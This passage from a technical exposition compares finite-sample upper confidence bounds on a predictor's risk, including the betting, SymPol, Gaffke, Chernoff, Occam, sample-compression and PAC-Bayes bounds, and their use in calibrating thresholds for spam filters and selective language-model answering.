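We take this step only if none of A₀, …, A_k has reached 1/δ. With all the other data fixed, raising Y_i can only raise the averages, so the condition for continuing can exclude only large values of Y_i. Removing these values cannot raise the expected contribution of Y_i − 1 above zero. Each step therefore cannot raise the expected value of the stopped sequence, which starts at A₀ = 1. By Markov's inequality, the sequence stops at a value of 1/δ or more with probability at most δ.

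SymPol also gives an explicit limit on the risk,

p ≤ 1 − max over k ≥ 1 of (δB_k)^(1/k),

where B_k is the average product of 1 − X_i over all sets of k points. Ming and colleagues compute all these averages in time proportional to n(ln n)². The limit is never above the betting limit, but the gain can be tiny. For the improved spam filter it changes only the fifth decimal place.

Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, found an independent proof for the betting statistic. They look for a function of the data that is never negative, is at least 1 whenever the test rejects, and has expectation at most δ. Such a function proves that the test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most δ. They construct one by raising the stake θ gradually from zero and stopping when the capital first reaches 1/δ. With the same method they extend the Clopper–Pearson test to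 graded data, and they show that one may use the smaller of its p-value and the betting p-value without any correction. (A p-value is the smallest δ at which a test rejects.)

### The Gaffke bound

Gaffke's 2005 paper also contains a stronger conjecture, about a limit that uses random weights. To compute the upper limit on the risk:

```
gaffke_limit(losses, delta):
    add one extra loss equal to 1
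    repeat many times:
        draw an independent exponential weight for each of the n + 1 losses
        record the weighted average of the n + 1 losses
    return the (1 − delta) quantile of the recorded averages
```

The exponential weights, divided by their sum, are uniformly distributed over all sets of n + 1 non-negative weights that add up to 1. The lengths of the pieces formed by cutting the interval from 0 to 1 at n random points have the same distribution.

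Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, arrived at the same limit without knowing Gaffke's work, and their derivation explains the extra loss. It sorts the observed losses in increasing order and considers the probabilities that a new loss falls below the smallest, between the smallest and the second smallest, and so on. If the losses have a continuous distribution, these probabilities are distributed like the lengths of the pieces when the unit interval is cut at uniformly random points. For any given lengths, the most pessimistic assumption moves the probability in each gap to the gap's upper end, so the probability above the largest observed loss moves to 1, the largest possible loss. The weighted average is the mean of this pessimistic distribution, and the limit is a high quantile of that mean as the lengths vary.

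This argument doesn't prove that the limit is valid, because the same sample determines both the gaps and the loss values. Learned-Miller and Thomas proved validity for losses that take only the value 1 and one smaller value, and left the general case as a conjecture. Vlassis and Thomas proved Gaffke's conjecture in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables* (July 2026). The limit is therefore valid for independent losses in [0,1] with a common mean, at every sample size and every δ.

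For binary losses, the Gaffke bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound. With k mistakes, the weighted average is the total length of k + 1 pieces, one for each mistake and one for the extra loss. The pieces are interchangeable, so this total has the same distribution as the position of the (k + 1)th cut from the left. That cut lies beyond p exactly when at most k of the n cuts fall below p, which has the same probability as at most k heads in n flips of a coin with bias p. Setting this probability to δ gives the Clopper–Pearson bound.

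For the forecaster with constant losses, the weighted average is 0.3 + 0.7D, where D is the weight of the extra loss. This weight exceeds t with probability (1 − t)¹⁰⁰, so its 95% quantile is 0.0295 and the limit is 0.321, the same as for betting.

### The order of the bounds

Gaffke already knew that this limit is never above the betting limit. To prove it, let w₀ be the exponential weight of the extra loss and w₁, …, wₙ the other weights. With Y_i = (1 − X_i)/(1 − m), the weighted average exceeds m exactly when w₀ exceeds S = ∑(Y_i − 1)w_i. Given S, this has probability exp(−S) if S is positive and 1 otherwise, which is at most exp(−θS) for every θ between 0 and 1. The expectation of exp(−θS) over the weights is 1/∏(1 − θ + θY_i), the reciprocal of the gambler's capital. Choosing the θ that maximizes the capital shows that the weighted average exceeds m with probability at most 1/W(m).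 So if W(m) is at least 1/δ, the Gaffke limit is at most m.

Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, prove that SymPol lies between the two. Together with the chord inequality and Pinsker's inequality, this gives the following order on every sample:

Gaffke ≤ SymPol ≤ betting ≤ Chernoff ≤ Hoeffding.

Bentkus's bound and the empirical Bernstein bound have no fixed place in this order. The table shows all the limits for three samples at δ = 0.05. The middle sample has the losses of 0.05 and 0.15 from the discussion of the tail bound.

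| Upper limit on the risk | 1,000 binary losses, 20 mistakes | 1,000 losses, half 0.05 and half 0.15 | 100 losses, all 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.0587 | 0.1387 | 0.422 |
| Chernoff | 0.0328 | 0.1248 | 0.418 |
| Bentkus | 0.0315 | 0.1216 | 0.406 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.0406 | 0.1129 | 0.387 |
| Betting | 0.0328 | 0.1041 | 0.321 |
| SymPol | 0.0328 | 0.1041 | 0.321 |
| Gaffke | 0.0289 | 0.1040 | 0.321 |

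Only the Gaffke bound does well on all three samples. On binary losses it avoids the extra factor in the Chernoff, betting and SymPol bounds. On graded losses it also benefits from their low variance.

### How close the Gaffke bound is to optimal

Ming and colleagues compare the Gaffke bound with the best any valid method could achieve on large samples of independent, identically distributed losses. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single loss. The comparison has three parts, which differ in how δ changes with n.

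If δ stays fixed and σ is positive, the Gaffke limit lies about zσ/√n above X̄, where z is the normal quantile. The central limit theorem gives the same margin, but the Gaffke limit's guarantee holds at every sample size. Betting and SymPol also adapt to σ, but they have √(2 ln(1/δ)) in place of z. At δ = 0.05 the two multipliers are again 2.45 for Betting and SymPol and 1.64 for Gaffke.

If δ shrinks to zero more slowly than exponentially in n, the excess is about σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n). No method valid for every distribution on [0,1] can reduce this by a constant fraction.

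If δ shrinks exponentially with n, say δ = exp(−cn), the limit approaches the largest mean of any distribution on [0,1] within relative entropy c of the true one, instead of approaching the risk. No valid method can do better, and betting and SymPol reach the same value. For binary losses this value is kl⁻¹(p | c), so the Chernoff bound is optimal there too. For graded losses, the Chernoff bound generally gives a higher limit.

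The Gaffke bound is the only method known to Ming and colleagues that is optimal in all three senses, but it is inadmissible, meaning that another valid method is never worse and sometimes better. For two data points, they find the unique best improvement on Gaffke's p-value, which lowers it by at most 0.052. For three or more, they construct a 95% interval that is never longer than Gaffke's and is shorter for some samples. The improvement made little difference in their simulations, so it is mainly of theoretical interest.

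Every limit ranks the possible samples from most to least favourable. Bissias and Learned-Miller (2026), in *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound*, show that no valid limit with the same ranking as Gaffke's is better on any sample. A better method must therefore rank at least one pair of samples differently.

### Widths in simulations

Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, compared nine two-sided 95% intervals on 3,321 distributions of losses that can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and calculated coverage by enumerating every possible outcome instead of by random simulation. The table gives the average width of some of the intervals, and their lowest coverage for any distribution at n = 30.

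| Interval | Width, n = 5 | Width, n = 10 | Width, n = 30 | Lowest coverage, n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 0.648 | 0.472 | 0.268 | 95.4% |
| Betting, γ chosen in sequence | 0.797 | 0.592 | 0.323 | 94.6% |
| Hoeffding | 0.878 | 0.728 | 0.470 | 99.1% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.847 | 100% |
| Student's t | 0.619 | 0.451 | 0.251 | 31.4% |

The betting interval here is an earlier version by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which chooses each γ using only the losses before it. Its coverage of 94.6% results from numerical approximations in the comparison. Student's t, the standard textbook interval, is slightly narrower than Gaffke's, but for some distributions it covers the mean less than a third of the time. For 10 points, the empirical Bernstein interval spans the whole range from 0 to 1.

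Ming and colleagues ran simulations with up to 1,000 points. In one set, with five distributions and five repetitions each, the Gaffke interval was shorter than the betting, SymPol and other intervals in every setting. In another set, with 250 or 1,000 repetitions per setting, they compared it with the empirical Berry–Esseen interval of Austern and Mackey, which has the same width as Gaffke's in the limit of large samples. The table shows average widths for n = 1,000 at the 95% level. For comparison, the last column gives the width of the two-sided Chernoff interval when X̄ equals the true mean.

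| Distribution of the loss | Gaffke | Berry–Esseen | Chernoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin with bias 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Coin with bias 0.1 | 0.038 | 0.070 | 0.052 |
| Uniform on [0,1] | 0.037 | 0.066 | 0.086 |
| Beta(2, 5), skewed with mean 0.29 | 0.021 | 0.048 | 0.078 |
| Beta(20, 20), concentrated near 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.037 | 0.086 |

The Chernoff interval is about 1.4 times as wide as Gaffke's for coins and eight times as wide for the most concentrated losses. The Berry–Esseen widths are somewhat too large because the simulations computed that interval on a coarse grid to save time.

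The Gaffke bound is now fast to compute. Computing it with random weights becomes inefficient for very small δ, so Abraham uses a numerical integral instead. For data that take a limited number of known values, such as ratings or test scores, this gives both endpoints in less than a millisecond at any sample size. Abraham has released the method as packages for Python and R.

### Which mean each bound controls

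All these bounds apply to the risk if every data point comes from the same distribution. They can differ when the expectations are unequal, as in the designed sample of work and private messages, where the error probabilities were 0 and 0.20. The Chernoff bound limits the average of the expectations, which is 0.10 in that sample. Ming and colleagues prove that betting and SymPol also limit the average.

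The theorem behind the Gaffke bound gives a weaker guarantee in this situation. Bissias and Learned-Miller point out that Gaffke's lower limit is guaranteed to be below the largest of the expectations, not below their average. Replacing each loss by one minus the loss shows that the upper limit is guaranteed to be above the smallest expectation. In the designed sample the smallest expectation is zero, so this guarantee is trivial.

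For binary losses, a result that Hoeffding proved in 1956 fills this gap. For a given average expectation, the probability of k or fewer mistakes is greatest when all the expectations are equal, provided that k is at least one below the expected number of mistakes. The Clopper–Pearson limit therefore covers the average at the usual values of δ, as long as the average is below 1 − 1/n.

The proofs for betting and SymPol also allow the losses to be dependent, provided each loss has the same expected value whatever the other losses turn out to be. Vlassis and Thomas prove the Gaffke bound only for independent losses.

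### What still favours the Chernoff bound

For a single test on held-out data, there is little reason to report the Chernoff limit if the individual losses are available. Clopper–Pearson is at least as good for binary losses and just as easy to compute, and the Gaffke bound is at least as good for graded ones.

The Chernoff bound, however, needs only X̄ and n, which are often all that published evaluations report. If a paper states that a forecaster's average loss was 0.3 on 100 days, a reader can calculate the limit of 0.418 but not the one of 0.321. Bentkus's bound uses the same two numbers and is often slightly better. *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers* (Phan and Learned-Miller, 2026) studies the best possible limit among those that rank samples by their average. Except in special cases, it gives no formula for this limit and approximates it by solving an optimisation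 problem.

The Chernoff bound is also much easier to use in proofs. It is an explicit function of n, q and p, so one can solve it for the sample size, add it up over many predictors or average its exponential over a distribution of predictors. A quantile of randomly weighted averages allows none of this directly. Phan and Learned-Miller acknowledge that their own bounds "cannot be directly used in mathematical proofs" because they have no closed form. Proofs that cover many predictors also tend to use a very small δ for each one, and the Chernoff bound loses least on binary losses when δ is very small.

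## Choosing among finitely many predictors or thresholds

Every upper limit so far assumes that the predictor doesn't depend on the test sample. But a company often scores many candidate filters on the same labelled messages and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. The Chernoff risk bound for a single fixed filter does not hold for a filter chosen this way. Allowing each candidate's bound a smaller probability of failure restores the guarantee.

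### The luckiest of a thousand useless filters

Suppose 1,000 filters label messages by flipping a fair coin, so each has a risk of 0.5, and the company tests them all on the same 100 messages. Any given filter makes 37 or fewer mistakes on only 0.6% of samples. But if the filters' coin flips are independent, at least one of the 1,000 makes that few mistakes 99.8% of the time.

The best filter typically makes about 34 mistakes. Applying the Chernoff bound at δ = 0.05 as if this filter were the only one tested gives an upper limit of 0.461 on its risk, which is below the true value. The limit is too low whenever a filter makes 37 or fewer mistakes, which happens for the best filter 99.8% of the time.

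The bound still works for each filter considered alone, since its limit is too low on far fewer than 5% of samples. But keeping the filter with the fewest mistakes introduces selection bias, because it favors filters for which the sample is misleading. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after each candidate takes one trial shot. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's-eye by luck and take the place of a good one.

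### Dividing the error probability

Suppose there are M candidates, and the company fixes the list before it sees the sample. Apply the Chernoff risk bound to each candidate with error probability δ/M. By the union bound, the probability that any of the M limits is too low is at most M × δ/M = δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate j satisfies

p_j ≤ kl⁻¹(X̄_j | ln(M/δ)/n),

where p_j is its risk and X̄_j its empirical risk. Because the limits all hold together, the company may choose any candidate, for any reason, and use its limit. The candidates' mistakes can be dependent, as they usually are when all the filters see the same messages.

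The limit for the coin-flipping filter with 34 mistakes rises from 0.461 to 0.561, which is above the true risk. Any of the 1,000 limits is now too low only if some filter makes 28 or fewer mistakes, which happens on about 0.6% of samples.

The table shows the limit for a winner with 20 mistakes on 1,000 messages, at δ = 0.05.

| Number of candidates M | Upper limit on the winner's risk |
|---|---|
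| 1 | 0.0328 |
| 10 | 0.0379 |
| 100 | 0.0423 |
| 1,000 | 0.0464 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0571 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0666 |

The limit grows slowly with M because M appears only inside a logarithm. With 1,000 candidates, ln(M/δ) is 9.9, compared with 3.0 for one candidate, so the company needs 3.3 times as much data to get the same limit from the same empirical risk. The Clopper–Pearson limit for 1,000 candidates, with δ/M in place of δ, is 0.0432. The Chernoff limit is 1.14 times as far above X̄ as this limit, compared with 1.4 times for a single filter.

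M must count every filter the company could have chosen, including those it discards without reporting. The formula doesn't cover filters the company designs after seeing scores on the same sample, unless they were already on the list.

The alternative is to test the winner on fresh data. Suppose the company picks a filter using 500 of its 1,000 messages and tests only that filter on the other 500. If it errs on 2% of them, the limit is 0.0393, below 0.0464. For the same empirical risk, splitting the data in half gives a lower limit than the union bound whenever M is larger than 1/δ, because 2 ln(1/δ) is then smaller than ln(M/δ). But the choice of winner is less reliable with half the data, and the winner will usually do somewhat worse on the second half because it was selected for doing well on the first.

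### When the list is too long

Seldin gives an example in which no correction could help. There are 2n students, and the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or odd day. The list contains every possible rule, so M = 2²ⁿ. For any sample of n students, some rule makes no mistakes. But the sample gives no information about the birthdays of the remaining students, who make up at least half of the total, so that rule's expected risk is at least 1/4.

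With no mistakes, the corrected Chernoff limit is 1 − (δ/M)^(1/n). Here this equals 1 − δ^(1/n)/4, which is always above 3/4, so the limit is valid but, as it should be, too high to be useful.

The union bound can also be loose. If all 1,000 candidates make identical predictions, their limits fail on the same samples, and no correction is necessary. Langford shows that a general improvement would have to use information about how the candidates are related. The proof uses a problem in which each classifier reads its own feature of the data, and the features disagree with the correct label independently of one another. If every classifier's risk equals its Clopper–Pearson limit for a chosen number of mistakes, the probability that at least one limit fails is at least δ − δ². For δ = 0.05 this is 4.75%, close to the allowed 5%.

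### Unequal shares and description length

The M candidates don't need equal shares of δ. Give candidate j a weight π_j ≥ 0, where the weights add up to at most 1, and apply the bound to it with error probability π_jδ. The total is still at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every candidate satisfies

p_j ≤ kl⁻¹(X̄_j | [ln(1/π_j) + ln(1/δ)]/n).

This is the Occam bound, which Langford traces to a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues. Seldin calls δ a "confidence budget" to distribute among the candidates. Equal weights of 1/M give the previous formula. The bound also allows an infinite list of candidates if one can number them, since weights such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... add up to 1.

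Suppose the company expects to choose one particular filter from its 1,000 and gives it half of δ, dividing the rest equally among the other 999. If it does choose that filter, with 20 mistakes on 1,000 messages, the limit is 0.0345 instead of 0.0464. If it chooses another filter with the same number of mistakes, the limit is 0.0475. The expected filter's limit falls by much more than the others' limits rise, again because each limit depends only on the logarithm of the filter's share of δ.

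The company must fix the weights before it sees the sample. If it could give all the weight to its chosen filter afterwards, it would be using the uncorrected bound, which fails for the coin-flipping filters. The weights resemble a Bayesian prior, but they don't have to represent anyone's beliefs. The bound is still valid when the weights are poorly chosen, though it is looser.

One way to choose the weights is to write each predictor as a string of bits and set π_j = 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of predictor j's string. These weights add up to at most 1 if no string is the beginning of another (Kraft's inequality). Since ln(1/π_j) = L ln 2, each bit adds about 0.69 to the numerator in the bound. A shorter description therefore gives a predictor a smaller upper limit on its risk, which is why the bound is named after Occam's razor.

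For 20 mistakes on 1,000 messages, the limit is 0.046 with a 10-bit description, 0.123 with 100 bits and 0.55 with 1,000 bits. With one bit per message, a description could list the correct labels, and the limit exceeds 1/2 even for a filter that makes no mistakes.

Seldin applies the bound to binary decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions and give a label at the end. Seldin counts 2 to the power 2ᵈ trees of depth d, one for each way of labelling the 2ᵈ endpoints. Together, the trees of depth d get 1/2ᵈ⁺¹ of δ, divided equally among them, so each tree takes 2ᵈ + d + 1 bits. This is 12 bits at depth 3, 38 at depth 5 and 1,035 at depth 10. With 20 mistakes on 1,000 points, the limit on the risk is 0.049 at depth 3 and 0.074 at depth 5, but the bound gives no useful limit at depth 10.

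A description can also record the choices a learning algorithm makes as it runs, such as "second option, third option, first option". Langford used such descriptions to bound the risk of decision trees on several standard datasets. Training on all the data gave bounds that were always below 1. On some of the smaller datasets, these bounds were better than testing on a held-out fifth of the data.

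A predictor with real-valued parameters has no finite description unless we round them. PAC-Bayes avoids this by drawing the predictor at random, and sample compression avoids it by describing the predictor through its training data.

### Sample compression

A decision stump is a classifier that compares one feature with a cut-off. The cut-off can be any real number, so there are infinitely many stumps. But suppose the learning algorithm always sets the cut-off to the value of that feature in one of the training points. Then the position of that point in the sample, the choice of feature and the direction of the comparison determine the stump. With 1,000 points and 50 features, there are 1,000 × 50 × 2 = 100,000 possible stumps.

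Each stump's cut-off depends on the data, so the stumps are not fixed in advance. But if we fix which sample point sets the cut-off, for example the 17th, the stump depends on that point alone, and the other 999 points are held out. We can therefore apply the Chernoff risk bound on those 999 points and use the union bound over the 100,000 descriptions. If the chosen stump makes 20 mistakes on its held-out points, the upper limit on its risk is 0.054.

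The same argument works for any predictor that a fixed rule can rebuild from k of the n training points. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced this idea, called sample compression, in 1986. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k points out of n. If each size k from 0 to n − 1 gets a share 1/n of δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

p ≤ kl⁻¹(X̄_rest | [ln C(n, k) + ln n + ln(1/δ)]/(n − k)),

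where X̄_rest is the average loss on the n − k points that the rule doesn't use. The bound holds for all subsets at once, so the learning algorithm may look at the whole sample when it decides which points to keep. (Langford's version for binary losses has n in place of n − k as the number of test points, which makes the limit slightly too low.)

The number of subsets grows quickly with k, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 points out of 1,000. With 20 mistakes on the remaining points, the limit is 0.057 for k = 1, 0.115 for k = 10 and 0.256 for k = 50. Langford found that the bound did not work well for support vector machines on eight datasets, even though these classifiers depend only on the training points nearest their decision boundary and so seem well suited to it.

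Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2025), in *Sample Compression Unleashed*, got better results with Pick-To-Learn, a method that Paccagnan and colleagues proposed in 2024. The method starts from an initial model and adds the data point on which the model has the largest loss to the compression set. It then trains the model on that set, and repeats these steps until the model makes no mistakes on the remaining points.

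In one experiment, the method trained a neural network to distinguish handwritten zeros from eights. The final network depended on about 92 of 10,597 training images and had a test error of 0.25%. At δ = 0.01, the union bound over subsets gave an upper limit of 5.05% on its risk. A specialised bound that applies only when there are no mistakes on the remaining training images gave a much tighter limit of 1.04%.

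Bazinet and colleagues also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The compression set was 0.8% of the training data, the test error was 5.6%, and the upper bound on the risk was 13.9%. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound, so using a larger model doesn't loosen the bound if it needs the same number of training points. Conventional training on all the data gave a lower test error, 4.2%, but no such guarantee.

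Their bound for losses in [0,1] has an extra term, ln(2√(n − k)), in the numerator because their proof bounds the expected exponential of (n − k) kl(X̄_rest, p), as PAC-Bayes proofs do. Applying the Chernoff risk bound separately to each subset removes the term, which lowers the limit for the zeros and eights from 5.05% to 5.00%.

### A p-value for a target risk

A company often has one trained model and only needs to set a threshold. Suppose a spam filter scores each message and blocks those that score above the threshold. The company wants the threshold that blocks the most spam while keeping the risk at or below a target α.

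For each threshold, it can test the hypothesis that the risk is above α. The Chernoff tail bound gives the p-value

P = exp(−n kl(min(X̄, α), α)).

A small P is evidence that the risk is at most α. The minimum sets P to 1 when X̄ is above α, since such a sample is no evidence of a low risk.

For any u between 0 and 1, P is at most u exactly when the Chernoff limit with error probability u is at most α. If the true risk is above α, P can be at most u only when this limit is below the true risk, which happens with probability at most u. P is therefore a valid p-value.

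For 20 mistakes on 1,000 messages, the p-value is 0.143 for a target of 0.03, 0.0018 for 0.04 and 0.000005 for 0.05. At δ = 0.05 the company can certify the last two targets, which are the ones above the upper limit of 0.0328.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses the smaller of this p-value and the one from Bentkus's binomial bound. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that the combined p-value certifies a threshold whenever Hoeffding's inequality does. This follows from Pinsker's inequality. The paper still reports looser certificates in its main results, partly "to preserve the zero-violation narrative". But a valid method may exceed the target on a fraction δ of samples, so an occasional violation is not evidence against the tighter p-value.

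If the company tests 1,000 thresholds on the same sample, the union bound requires a p-value of at most δ/1000 = 0.00005 for each. A threshold with 20 mistakes would then pass for a target of 0.05 but not for 0.04. However, the company can avoid this correction by using the natural order of the thresholds.

### Monotone risk

Let the loss be 1 if the filter blocks a legitimate message and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold never increases this loss, so it never increases the risk. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) shows that no union bound is necessary in such cases.

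Some predictors return a set of answers, such as all the diagnoses that a doctor should still consider after a brain scan. Missing a stroke can count as a much larger loss than missing a harmless condition. A parameter controls the size of the set, and larger sets have smaller losses. The aim is to find the smallest sets whose risk is at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Under their rule, the company computes the filter's ordinary upper limit at every threshold, using the full δ each time. It then picks the lowest threshold for which the limit is below α there and at all higher thresholds.

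The proof needs the upper limit to be correct at only one threshold. Assume that the risk changes continuously with the threshold, and let t* be the lowest threshold at which the risk is at most α. The risk at t* is exactly α unless t* is the lowest threshold available. If the rule picks a threshold with a risk above α, that threshold must be lower than t*, so the rule also found an upper limit below α at t*. That limit was too low, because the true risk at t* is α, and the probability of such an error is at most δ.

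The company doesn't know t*, but t* depends only on the distribution of messages, not on the sample, so the guarantee for a single fixed predictor applies to it. With 20 mistakes at the chosen threshold, the relevant limit is 0.0328, however many thresholds the company considers.

The argument works with any valid upper limit for a fixed predictor. Bates and colleagues compared several such limits for losses in [0,1] and recommended a betting bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas.

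### Testing in a fixed order

Some risks are not monotone in the threshold. Suppose a program lists the objects in a photograph, and its loss is the fraction of listed objects that are wrong. If one of three listed objects is wrong, the loss is 1/3. A stricter threshold might remove a correct object, which would raise the loss to 1/2.

*Learn then Test* handles such cases with fixed-sequence testing, which it traces to a 1991 paper by Bauer on clinical trials. The company chooses an order for the thresholds before it sees the sample. It then tests them one at a time:

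```
fixed_sequence(thresholds in order, delta):
    certified = empty list
    for each threshold t:
        if p_value(t) > delta:
            stop
        add t to certified
    return certified
```

Every test uses the full δ. This is valid because the procedure cannot get past the first threshold in the order whose risk is above α without certifying it, so it can certify a bad threshold only if it certifies this one. Since the order is fixed, this is one particular threshold, and its p-value is at most δ with probability at most δ.

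The proof doesn't assume that the risk is monotone. A good order only makes it more likely that the procedure certifies something useful. Starting with the thresholds most likely to be safe usually works well, but one failure ends the search, even if many later thresholds would have passed.

To reduce this danger, the company can start at several points in the order and divide δ among them. With 20 starting points, each test uses δ/20 in place of δ. For 20 mistakes on 1,000 messages, the upper limit is then 0.0393, compared with 0.0328 for one starting point and 0.0464 for a union bound over 1,000 thresholds. *Learn then Test* also describes a more general method in which each threshold starts with its own share of δ, which goes to its neighbours if the threshold is certified.

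Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the methods on photographs from the MS COCO dataset, which covers 80 object classes. They used 4,000 photographs to choose among 1,001 thresholds. With a target of 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the median number of listed objects was 6 with fixed-sequence testing and 5 with the union bound. The gain from fixed-sequence testing was small because 4,000 points already give fairly tight limits, and the number of thresholds affects the union bound's limits only through its logarithm.

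### Deciding when a language model should answer

These methods are often used to let a model answer only when it is confident enough. The risk is then the error rate among the questions it answers. A stricter threshold usually, but not always, lowers this rate, and it leaves fewer answers to test. For a fixed threshold, the number of answers is random, but given that number, the errors are independent and each answer is wrong with probability equal to the risk. The usual bounds therefore apply with the number of answers in place of n.

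One of the methods compared in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the union bound to choose a threshold. The method tests 20 candidate thresholds, each at level δ/20, with the Clopper–Pearson bound and selects the largest one that passes. If none passes, the model answers nothing. At δ = 0.05, this method needs at least 597 answers without an error to certify a risk of 1%, compared with 299 for a fixed-sequence test.

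*ThinkJev* (2026) uses fixed-sequence testing to determine which decisions a component called System 1 may answer. The test starts at the strictest confidence threshold and stops at the first failure. It counts each group of decisions, rather than each decision, as one data point, which is a sensible precaution if decisions in the same group are related.

With Alibaba's language model Qwen3.5-27B and a target risk of 5%, the chosen threshold let System 1 answer 24.5% of the decisions in a separate test set, with an error rate of 3.9%. For the three Qwen3.5 models in the experiment, the error rate never exceeded the target when the threshold accepted any decisions, but the threshold often accepted none. It accepted some at three of the four targets for the 27B model, at two for the 4B model and only at the 10% target for the 9B model.

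The fixed order explains some of these failures. A target of 1% requires about 300 accepted groups even if they contain no errors, and the strictest thresholds accept the fewest groups. If System 1 makes mistakes on its most confident answers, the test stops before it reaches the thresholds that accept more. Starting at a less strict threshold would help, as long as the company chooses it without looking at the sample it uses for the tests. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest setting aside part of the data to find a good order.

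The newer Qwen3.8-27B passed all four targets, but at the 10% target its error rate on the test set was 10.5%. *ThinkJev* reports this as a violation, but the theory allows the true risk to exceed the target with probability up to δ. The true risk may also be below 10%, since the interval for the error rate runs from 9.5% to 11.7%.

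## Averaging over predictors with PAC-Bayes

Dividing δ among candidates doesn't work for a continuum of predictors, such as neural networks with real-valued weights, because almost all of them would get a share of zero. PAC-Bayes instead bounds the average risk of many predictors.

### Two distributions over predictors

The company chooses a distribution P over filters before looking at the sample. It then looks at the sample and chooses a second distribution Q, in any way it likes. To label a message, it draws a filter at random from Q and uses that filter's label. Most authors call P the prior and Q the posterior, although Q need not come from Bayes' rule.

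Write X̄_h and p_h for the empirical risk and the risk of a filter h, and X̄_Q and p_Q for their averages when h comes from Q. The relative entropy

KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over filters h drawn from Q

measures how far Q has moved from P. It is zero if Q = P and infinite if Q can produce filters that P rules out. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

kl(X̄_Q, p_Q) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n.

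As before, the upper inverse of kl turns this into an upper limit on p_Q. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) credits the bound in this form to Seeger (2002) and Maurer (2004). David McAllester introduced PAC-Bayes in the late 1990s with a looser version of the bound.

Suppose P gives equal probability to 1,000 filters, and Q gives equal probability to the 50 that make the fewest mistakes. Then Q(h)/P(h) is 20 for each of the 50, so KL(Q‖P) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0. If these filters average 20 mistakes on 1,000 messages, the limit on their average risk at δ = 0.05 is 0.0467. If Q instead puts all its probability on one filter with 20 mistakes, KL(Q‖P) is ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 and the limit rises to 0.0530.

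For a neural network, P might add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each starting weight, and Q might add the same noise to each trained weight. KL(Q‖P) is then the sum of the squared changes in the weights, divided by 2σ². The number of weights doesn't appear in this formula, so a large network can have a small KL if training moves its weights only a little compared with the noise the network tolerates.

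The limit applies to the risk averaged over the predictors, as Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out. An average risk of 0.03 could mean that every filter errs on 3% of messages, or that 3% of the filters err on every message and the rest never err. If the company draws a new filter for each message, its long-run error rate is 3% in both cases. If it draws one filter and keeps it, it might keep one that errs on every message. Olivier Catoni developed separate bounds for a single draw.

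For neural networks, X̄_Q is an average over infinitely many networks, so people usually estimate it by drawing some networks from Q and averaging their empirical risks. These risks are independent numbers in [0,1], so the Chernoff risk bound gives an upper limit on X̄_Q to use in its place. If 1,000 draws average 0.02, the limit is 0.0365 at an error probability of 0.01. With 10,000 draws, it falls to 0.0245.

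### Proof of the bound

The proof studies how far empirical risks stray from true risks under P. Define

W = the average of exp(n kl(X̄_h, p_h)) over filters h drawn from P.

W depends on the sample but not on Q. The first step, called a change of measure, relates an average under Q to one under P. For any function φ of the filter,

E_Q[φ(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(φ(h))],

where the subscript gives the distribution of h. To prove this, reweight the average under P by P(h)/Q(h) to get an average under Q:

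E_P[exp(φ(h))] ≥ E_Q[exp(φ(h) − ln(Q(h)/P(h)))].

The two sides can differ only because P may produce filters that Q cannot. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The right side is therefore at least exp(E_Q[φ(h)] − KL(Q‖P)), and taking logarithms proves the claim. With φ(h) = n kl(X̄_h, p_h), it becomes

n E_Q[kl(X̄_h, p_h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln W.

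The left side contains an average of divergences, but the theorem needs the divergence between two averages. The relative entropy is jointly convex, so Jensen's inequality gives kl(X̄_Q, p_Q) ≤ E_Q[kl(X̄_h, p_h)]. Joint convexity follows from the formula

kl(q, p) = the largest value of λq − ln(1 − p + p exp(λ)) over all λ.

For each λ, the expression is linear in q and convex in p, and the maximum of convex functions is convex.

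We still have to show that W is rarely large. Because the company chose P before seeing the sample, we can average over samples first and over filters second. For each fixed filter the sample is held-out data, so the expectation of exp(n kl(X̄_h, p_h)) is at most 2√n by a lemma of Maurer's. The expectation of W is therefore at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, W is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Substituting this into the earlier inequality and dividing by n gives the bound.

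The bound can fail only if W is large. Since W doesn't depend on Q, the bound holds for all Q at once without a union bound, and the company may choose Q by minimising the limit itself.

### Maurer's lemma

Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, considers independent, identically distributed losses in [0,1] with mean p and proves that

E[exp(n kl(X̄, p))] ≤ 2√n for n ≥ 8.

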